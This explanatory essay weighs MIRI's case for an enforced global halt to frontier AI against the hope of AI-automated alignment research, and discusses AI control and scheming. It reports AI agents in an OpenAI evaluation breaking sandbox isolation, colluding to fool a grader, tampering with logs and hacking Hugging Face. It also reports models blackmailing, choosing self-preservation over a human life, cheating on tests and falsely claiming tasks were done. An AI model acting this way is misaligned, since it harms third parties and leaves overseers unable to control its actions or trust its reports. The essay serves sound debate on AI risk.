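# The case for an enforced, indefinite global halt to frontier AI instead of more alignment research

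## What is the proposed halt, and who is asking for it?

The proposal is an enforced, worldwide halt to building more capable general AI. The halt would have no end date, and work would resume only once the world had met stated conditions. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's staff spent most of two decades working on how to make advanced AI safe, decided that they and everyone else were progressing too slowly, and now ask governments for a treaty.

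A halt differs from a pause, which has a set length or a defined trigger for starting or ending. Yudkowsky and Soares think a pause of a few months would change very little. But they do not want to give up superintelligence forever. MIRI (2024) wrote in its strategy update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it.

### How developers make a frontier model

The halt would apply to frontier training, the training of the most capable general AI models of the day. Such a model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish. Engineers then run the model on text, and a program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each number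 would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the numbers accordingly. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

In a later stage, the developers give the model tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a faulty program. They score the results and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers don't write goals directly into a model. Companies can and do put rules such as "never deceive the user" into the instructions a model receives, but the rule isn't written anywhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model. Whether the model follows it in a new situation depends on what training happened to produce. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told the Los Angeles Times, in *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), that developers know what data they put in but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after".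 That is an advocate's summary. Developers do shape their models' everyday behavior a good deal, and the dispute is over how far that influence extends.

A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate, whether or not the system has feelings. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when it could do otherwise. That last condition is the hardest to meet, because a weak system under close watch may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it is strong and unwatched.

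Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to take more than an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and by 2025 there were about 30 such models. One H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need about three centuries to do that much computation. Companies therefore use many thousands of chips at once. Proposals for a halt focus on this hardware because a government can count chips and find the buildings that house them, whereas anyone can copy software. The main legal device is a compute cap, a limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model.

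### The near-certain-doom position

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, it will almost surely kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the argument. AI progress does not stop at the human level, so systems far above it will probably follow soon after systems that match it. Such systems will very likely pursue goals, and because of how training works, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to defeat any human attempt to stop it. Soares does not claim to know how the end would come. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he compares his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure of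 the result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate.

Proponents state this view with varying confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as quoted in The Decoder's *“If anyone builds it, everyone dies,” researchers warn*. Soares made the weaker claim that this is "the most likely outcome" in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, written for the news site Zeteo in September 2026. In October he said on a podcast that he put the chance that humanity does not have another decade at more than 50%. That figure can be well below his confidence about what a superintelligence would do once it existed, because it also accounts for the possibility that nobody builds one by 2036 or that governments step in.

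### From research programme to treaty

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think the theory was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. He also helped start the AI race he now wants to end. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, to their first major backer. Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014 and is now its president.

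The research went badly by MIRI's own account. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme it had started in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". In a post on April 1, 2022, he announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, though Yudkowsky seriously believed its opening statement that humanity was not going to solve alignment.

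In spring 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*. Yudkowsky did not sign because, he wrote in TIME magazine, the letter asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe might take thirty years, and that a failure on the first real attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He called for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a compute cap that would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient. In the passage that drew the most attention, he said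 states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

MIRI followed him that year. According to its strategy update, its staff had lost more hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive than they expected. The TIME essay was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and in May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's new first aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood far more about it and could keep it out of reckless hands. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut a project down if they later decided they had to. One contributor dissented in a note to the update, arguing that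 research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that stronger technical arguments, aimed at regulators and laboratories, would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

MIRI's language hardened over 2024. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it spoke of hitting the brakes on frontier development "for a very long time". In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research. This was a very large demand from a small organisation, which expected to spend $5.6 million that year.

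The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on September 16, 2025, and became a New York Times bestseller. It is written for readers with no technical background and makes its argument partly through a story in which an AI escapes its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines, and eventually releases a virus. Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team published a fifteen-article draft treaty for the halt. The United States and China would sign first, and other states would then join. The draft includes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. MIRI offers it as an example of such an agreement and does not expect states to adopt it in one step.

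A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* to a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and then hacked other companies. About 700 of these agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases they tried to hide what they had done. Soares said on a podcast that the episode gave him hope because it had demonstrated parts of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. A week before the anniversary, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post viewed more than 150 million times that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

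MIRI was no longer the only group calling for a halt. On September 23, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called in TIME for a ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

### Three claims that people run together

The case for a halt contains three separate claims:

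- Alignment research will not succeed before someone builds superintelligence.
- Governments must therefore stop frontier training everywhere.
- They must enforce the stop against states that refuse, by force if nothing else works.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold all of these views, and critics often accept or reject them together. Many people accept one without the others, as MIRI's leaders did in 2022, when they already despaired of alignment research but were not campaigning for a treaty. MIRI explains that the obstacles to an international agreement looked so obvious that, until recently, it had much more hope for a technical solution, though it had little hope for that either. Despair about research is a reason to want a halt, but it doesn't show that governments could bring one about. MIRI defends its policy efforts only by comparing them with the alternatives. It called them "very unlikely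 to save us" and added that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

Enforcement needs a further argument. Someone can fear rogue superintelligence and want a treaty but still oppose bombing data centres to enforce it, because a strike on a nuclear power could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Readers of the TIME essay took this position as soon as the essay was published. But Soares considers rogue superintelligence at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and he compares strikes on data centres to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites. MIRI's draft allows force only in an emergency or after other measures have failed.

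Some people want to slow down without thinking that research is hopeless. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for the later stage of training that uses people's ratings as scores. He led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces and reprints his lectures from November 2026, in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now. On a podcast the same month, he asked for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, according to the paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz,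 2026). Yet he considers "just shut it down" harder than it sounds. He also presumably doesn't expect all alignment research to come too late, since his main job is running the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

Others think the danger is serious but make weaker claims than MIRI. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Soares says a similar view, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to superintelligence, has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. He is an advocate, and a run of resignations and public warnings is weaker evidence than a survey. But if he is right, many researchers could support a halt because a 10% risk is far too high, without believing that alignment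 research is bound to fail. That belief separates MIRI from most other people who are frightened of AI.

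## Why do these pessimists think alignment research cannot succeed in time?

Yudkowsky does not say that nobody could ever make a superintelligence safe. In the TIME essay, as Futurism quoted it, he allowed that people could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given "precision and preparation and new scientific insights". He expects companies to build it before anyone has those insights. His and Soares's writings supply five premises for that conclusion:

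1. Researchers can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over.
2. The first system strong enough to take over will differ from those in ways that matter.
3. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be able to repair the damage.
4. Researchers don't understand AI well enough to get it right the first time.
5. Capabilities are advancing faster than understanding, so researchers will still be in that position when someone builds superintelligence.

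The first four claims imply that alignment is hard, but someone could accept them and still expect researchers to solve it eventually. The pessimists conclude that researchers won't solve it before superintelligence arrives because they also think AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment research. A halt is meant to change that relative speed.

### Only one try

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the greatest difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before, but the ideas have to work after, "on the first try". Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI companies, quotes this passage in a hostile essay about the book, which S.K. reposted on the forum LessWrong with comments defending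 Yudkowsky and Soares.

The book illustrates why test results might not carry over to a more powerful AI with Mink, an imagined chatbot that a company trains to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander retells the example in his review on Astral Codex Ten. Training might leave Mink preferring artificial chat partners to human ones, or strings of nonsense to conversation. While Mink is weak, it can't get those things and benefits from pleasing its makers, so it tells them it wants good chats with people. It might even be sincere, just as someone who has never heard of opioids will honestly say that she wants ordinary things and not heroin. Her preference for heroin appears only once she can get it. Nobody dares to offer an AI the options that matter most in a test, such as escaping for good, so tests can't show whether it would take them.

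If engineers test a capable model by staging a fake opportunity to escape, the model may recognise the staging, and then its good behaviour shows only how it acts when it thinks someone is watching. S.K. thinks today's best models probably notice when someone is testing them, and adds that a model that knows it can't win has little reason to try.

Mechanize replies that most technologies develop gradually and that their safety measures develop with them. It compares future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could switch off like a tool but which couldn't conquer the world. It argues that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that engineers will be able to learn from what goes wrong.

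Yudkowsky and Soares compare developing AI gradually to trying to enslave young dragons. It would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, they argue, because the mature ones would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Mechanize objects that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter. That's fair, but the analogy does contain a real argument, which is that AIs' behaviour can change suddenly even if their capability rises smoothly, because whether an attack is worth trying depends on whether it would work. Slow growth gives people more time in any case, but it gives them more warnings only if AIs show bad goals before they can win.

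Alexander, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, also doubts the sudden jump in ability. The book's long story depends on a "parallel scaling technique" that makes an AI called Sable far smarter when it runs on all its maker's chips at once. In Astral Codex Ten, he calls this an extra, unjustified assumption that replaces a world of many competing AIs improving over years with one AI that suddenly turns dangerous. He has argued with the authors about this before and still doesn't understand why they expect it, so he can only point readers to their essay on the "sharp left turn", MIRI's name for a moment when an AI's abilities spread abruptly to new areas but its good behaviour does not.

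Kraus guesses that they have in mind something like the human brain, which grew several times larger than a chimpanzee's and made humans far more capable. He considers such a threshold possible but far from certain. MIRI offers the board game Go as a precedent. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, which is much harder to do in science or politics.

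### Could people recover from a failure?

The claim that humanity gets only "one try" also assumes that it could not recover from the first serious failure. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be far more capable than humanity because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI can sometimes get ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times the chips. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

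Kraus answers that intelligence isn't the same as power. People could stop a real system at the obstacles Sable overcomes in the story. Its makers could investigate when it starts thinking in a language they can't read, and laboratories that handle pathogens could tighten their security. Cheap language models could read everything a stronger one writes. There might also be billions of other capable AIs by then, with their own reasons to resist a takeover. Inventing microscopic self-replicating factories, which the story requires, might take a long time even for a mind somewhat better than ours.

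Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about other AIs by saying that humans wouldn't know how to keep those on their side either, and that the AIs could collude. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that uses AIs to watch AIs, since the watchers can fail at the same time as the AIs they watch. Still, the critics need to show only that people could recover from some failures, because engineers would then get more than one try, though nobody can say how many.

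### What researchers do not understand

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to parents who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Their main reason for expecting AI to end up with the wrong goals is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, yet it led to people who like ice cream and use contraception. Similarly, training that rewards helpfulness could produce a system that wants something that only accompanied helpfulness during training.

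Mechanize thinks evolution is the wrong analogy. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. The training algorithm adjusts every number in the network directly, much as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. On this view, an AI resembles a child more than a species, and upbringing is a decent guide to values. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. S.K. objects that plenty of people grow up where everyone condemns extramarital sex and have it anyway. Kraus adds, in the optimists' favour, that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can stop training, try clever test cases and make changes.

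Neither analogy proves much about superintelligence. But some people inside the companies agree with MIRI about the state of the field today. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Hubinger also wrote in his reply to Coxon that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. The disagreement is over what this lack of a plan implies. Engineers may not need a full understanding beforehand if they can improve safety step by step, but they do need one if they get only one try.

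### Thirty years of work and less than twenty to do it

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky based his estimate of thirty years on the history of AI. It took more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that solving safety could "very reasonably take at least half that long". By safety he meant only that the AI would not kill literally everyone. MIRI doubted that thirty years were left. In late 2024, it could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such a system were still two decades away.

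The thirty-year estimate is a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky doesn't break the work into parts or explain why safety should take half as long as AI did, and for much of those sixty years the field had few researchers and very slow computers. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were halved, because fifteen years is still too long if superintelligence arrives in five. A sceptic has more to gain by disputing the arrival date. Alexander describes people who do this by adding up delays: the years needed to build the system, for it to spread through the economy, and then for it to overtake humanity. He finds it hard to choose honest numbers that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade. That is a good reason to worry, but it is far below MIRI's near-certainty.

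The pessimists have better evidence about how fast AI capabilities are advancing than they did in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of the tasks AIs can complete was growing exponentially. *Have we already lost?*, a post from April 2026, notes that the trend held or accelerated over the following year, and concludes that nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. There is no comparable curve for how well researchers understand AI systems, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that companies must slow down so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", which suggests he thinks it is falling behind.

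The steep, smooth METR trend supports the pessimists' claim that capabilities are advancing fast, but not the sudden leap that the Sable story depends on. Mechanize also points out that models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, so at least one kind of safety improved alongside capability. AI might also speed up safety research, which Kraus calls perhaps the most important reason for optimism.

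### Could any evidence prove them wrong?

Mechanize also argues that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. It asks that a theory about what training does predict something about the models people already use, not that they produce a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

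Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Mechanize responds with an analogy to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but Mechanize argues that it would be silly to believe in such a plan without some specific sign of malice.

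The book's online supplement lists some behaviors that it says a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and wrote worms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize considers all of these behaviors distinctly human, and rare. S.K. offers a stranger example, a fixation on spirals in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

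The charge is about half right. Mechanize can't consistently claim both that the theory predicts nothing about current models and that it "would most naturally predict" models that people catch plotting. Companies train models to be friendly and try to train them not to cheat, so cheating that survives training is more informative than friendliness. But Mechanize has a point that Yudkowsky and Soares explain the data after the fact. They could have used their own account to predict that unwanted behaviour will persist and become more ambitious as models improve, instead of fading as companies patch it. Events in the summer of 2026 provided a rough test of that prediction.

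### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access and, in theory, no way to contact the others. Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

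The agents shared one server, from which they downloaded software packages, and some found a way to leave messages on it. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had also read the paper on the benchmark, which led them to expect a grader that would check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they set out to fool the grader.

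One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents took on experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. The agents were looking for clues to how the grader worked when they found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and on July 11 they got their own code running on the company's servers. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then "Yet goal solution." At least one other refused because the activity was malicious.

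It was all for nothing. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked the method, and most of the agents already had the flag.

This bears on whether tests can be trusted. The agents knew they were in an evaluation and spent days reasoning about how it would score them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues analysed showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% managed it on a small scale, making the log show one command while the machine ran another. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to trick the automated grader, not a human reader. They also did not alter their written reasoning, which is a large part of why anyone could reconstruct what happened. A model that also hid its reasoning would be much harder to study.

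OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. Agents that were meant to work alone also messaged each other more often, a habit OpenAI believes spread from exercises that trained agents to work as a team. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) adds that OpenAI was training the model to keep trying even when a task feels impossible. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that breaks into other companies, but the company trained for persistence and teamwork and got a habit that involved both. This is quite close to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the effects of training.

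However, that explanation comes only from OpenAI. The outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

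### How each side reads it

Yudkowsky and Soares had already counted the summer's hacks as a step towards the outcome in their book's title. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said controlled tests had shown such cheating and deception for months and called this real case a "wake-up call" (The Indian Express, *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). The incident also changed the views of people who had not been pessimists. The economist Joshua Gans had argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm, but in *It’s worse* (2026) he says the evidence has now come, much faster than he imagined. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by a writer whom Yudkowsky and Soares's book had left "distinctly underwhelmed".

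Others blame the company. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Indian Express that deceptive behaviour by a system is evidence about its developer's testing and containment. She considers it a category error to talk about what the software "wants". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators uncritically accepted a story that flatters the industry. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, gave a milder reading, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The outside investigators didn't check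 this claim, but if it's right, OpenAI had the means to catch the attack and hadn't switched them on.

The alignment concern is that the agents carried on with the attack after identifying it as out of bounds. Better containment might well have stopped the break-in, but it wouldn't explain that behavior. The agents' lack of malice doesn't reassure pessimists, because their argument for doom requires only a system that pursues its goal and treats other people's property, or lives, as irrelevant. Amodei made a related point in September, when he wrote that a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage". The agents' cooperation also makes it harder to count on AIs to keep each other in check.

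However, the incident supports the critics on the "one try" argument. The agents broke the rules while they were far too weak to take over anything, rather than behaving perfectly until they were strong enough to win, and OpenAI was able to shut down the runs and lock away the model. This looks like the middle stage that Mechanize described, in which failures are serious enough to learn from but small enough to survive. It is unclear how long that stage will last. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

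Learning from failures also depends on someone noticing them. An agent left the first note on the shared server on May 12, and an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant that earlier activity was. Their repairs accidentally wiped the board, and by July 8 the agents had a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Alexander had guessed in his review that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to waste any warning period they get. OpenAI had about six weeks between its team first seeing the activity and the attack. It has since put far more computing power into monitoring what its agents write as they reason, but we won't know whether it learned enough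 from this failure until it has run its next models.

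## Could AI systems do the alignment research themselves?

Yudkowsky's thirty-year estimate is for human researchers, and some AI companies hope to give the work to AI systems. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment for this purpose in 2023 and later disbanded it. Automating alignment research is now a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty. If AI systems could do decades of alignment work in months, a short pause might be enough, and a halt lasting decades would sacrifice a great deal for little gain.

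### The plan at its best

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research relies on AI passing through a stage where it is good enough to do the research but too weak to be dangerous. Lermen (2025), in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks sudden large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. MacAskill therefore expects a period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence when people can put "vast quantities of AI labour" to work on aligning the next generation of models.

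In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe how AI systems could do alignment research, then criticise the plan. Developers would first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The agents and human researchers would then work on aligning a slightly more capable successor and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If that chance were low enough, the successor would join the workforce and help align the model after it. Under this plan, each generation only has to help align the next, so nobody has to align a superintelligence in one step.

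Doing thirty years of work in six months would take a sixtyfold speed-up. That is more plausible for software, which a company can copy thousands of times and run day and night, than for a university department. Much of the work is also ordinary experimental science, such as changing how a model is trained and checking whether it lies less. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour this way. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at biology and computer science, and he expects that AI able to automate those fields could also automate the experimental part of alignment, provided it isn't sabotaging the work.

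Scher and colleagues concede that the plan "might work" if companies had a detailed version of it and were much more cautious than they are today, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble.

### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

Advocates of a halt mainly object that the first AIs roughly as capable as people may be unable to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, and that building more capable AIs, which would have a better chance, means taking on more of the risk the research was supposed to remove. Developers would also need the AIs doing the research to be aligned already, or a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones.

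This objection rules out using AI for alignment research only if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for that research. Carlsmith's replies to comments on his essay suggest the opposite order, because he expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do alignment research as well as the best humans. One commenter answered that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at doing alignment research. This is a good reply because politics and research are different skills. Carlsmith accepted that this might be true for some range of abilities, though he doesn't think it is the most likely case.

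Another proposal is AI control, a research programme that assumes a model may be misaligned and looks for safeguards that prevent a catastrophe anyway. Developers could then use research from a system they don't trust. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom MIRI cites, thinks this addresses a small part of the danger. His *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that the AI that kills everyone will probably be a later, stronger system whose alignment problem the early AIs failed to solve.

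Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied under the post that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research is worth a substantial share of the field's effort, even though control isn't a complete plan. Another commenter pointed out that developers who learn to get good research out of AIs can use it to build superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris said this objection would count against almost anything that gives developers more options, and he still considers better safety methods a good bet. But the commenter's worry is hard to dismiss, since alignment research won't catch up if capabilities research speeds up just as much.

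### Research that looks finished

Wentworth thinks alignment for superintelligence will be much harder to check than work such as a mathematical proof, which people can often check even if they couldn't have produced it. In his story, a company asks a roughly human-level AI for a solution and gets what he calls slop, an answer that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life, but it believes the answer and builds one. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because an argument that satisfies a particular group of researchers is easier to find than a solution. The AI doesn't have to be scheming for this to happen, so a perfect test for scheming wouldn't prevent the disaster.

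In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth illustrates the problem by imagining that he asks an AI whether a paper is missing any key idea. If the AI names one, he can usually check it, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. He gives an example from biology, where he found two measurements of how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals between nerve cells, one of about ten milliseconds and the other of about one. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both numbers, so someone has to notice that one group of researchers wasn't measuring what they thought they were.

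Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests that explanation, further experiments can test it. He also asked why missing ideas should be a bigger obstacle in alignment than in the search for better AI designs, where developers would also depend on AI suggestions. This is a strong answer for the experimental part of alignment. For the part that is more like philosophy or forecasting, he agrees that neither experiments nor proofs help much and that people's track record is worse. He also thinks it "very possible" that research into making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate. A company can see whether a new model performs better and try again if it doesn't.

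Bowkis and colleagues explain why AI-written safety research could be harder to check than human research. Training that rewards human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Today's failures are often cruder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

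Good individual results can also add up to a bad conclusion. Suppose ten experiments each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and makes every experiment useless, the chance that all ten miss the schemer is at least 10%. A company that treated the experiments as independent would greatly underestimate this risk. Copies of one AI share their training and so may share their assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods for breaking hard judgements into easier ones don't handle this well. They consider these open research problems and do not claim that automation must fail.

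### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested the part of the plan that is easiest to check. It covered ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users who are wrong, obeying disguised harmful requests and exploiting how a task is scored. Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, so a program could check whether a fix had worked.

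For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could build on each other's results. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, and wrote up each method before seeing its result. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program graded the trained model. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark's own data, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

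The grade on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. That mean drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

The agents' methods improved the models on all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

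For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

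Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The researchers submitted an idea and couldn't see its score and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, perhaps because nobody could debug them. Another comparison avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the human ideas made no difference.

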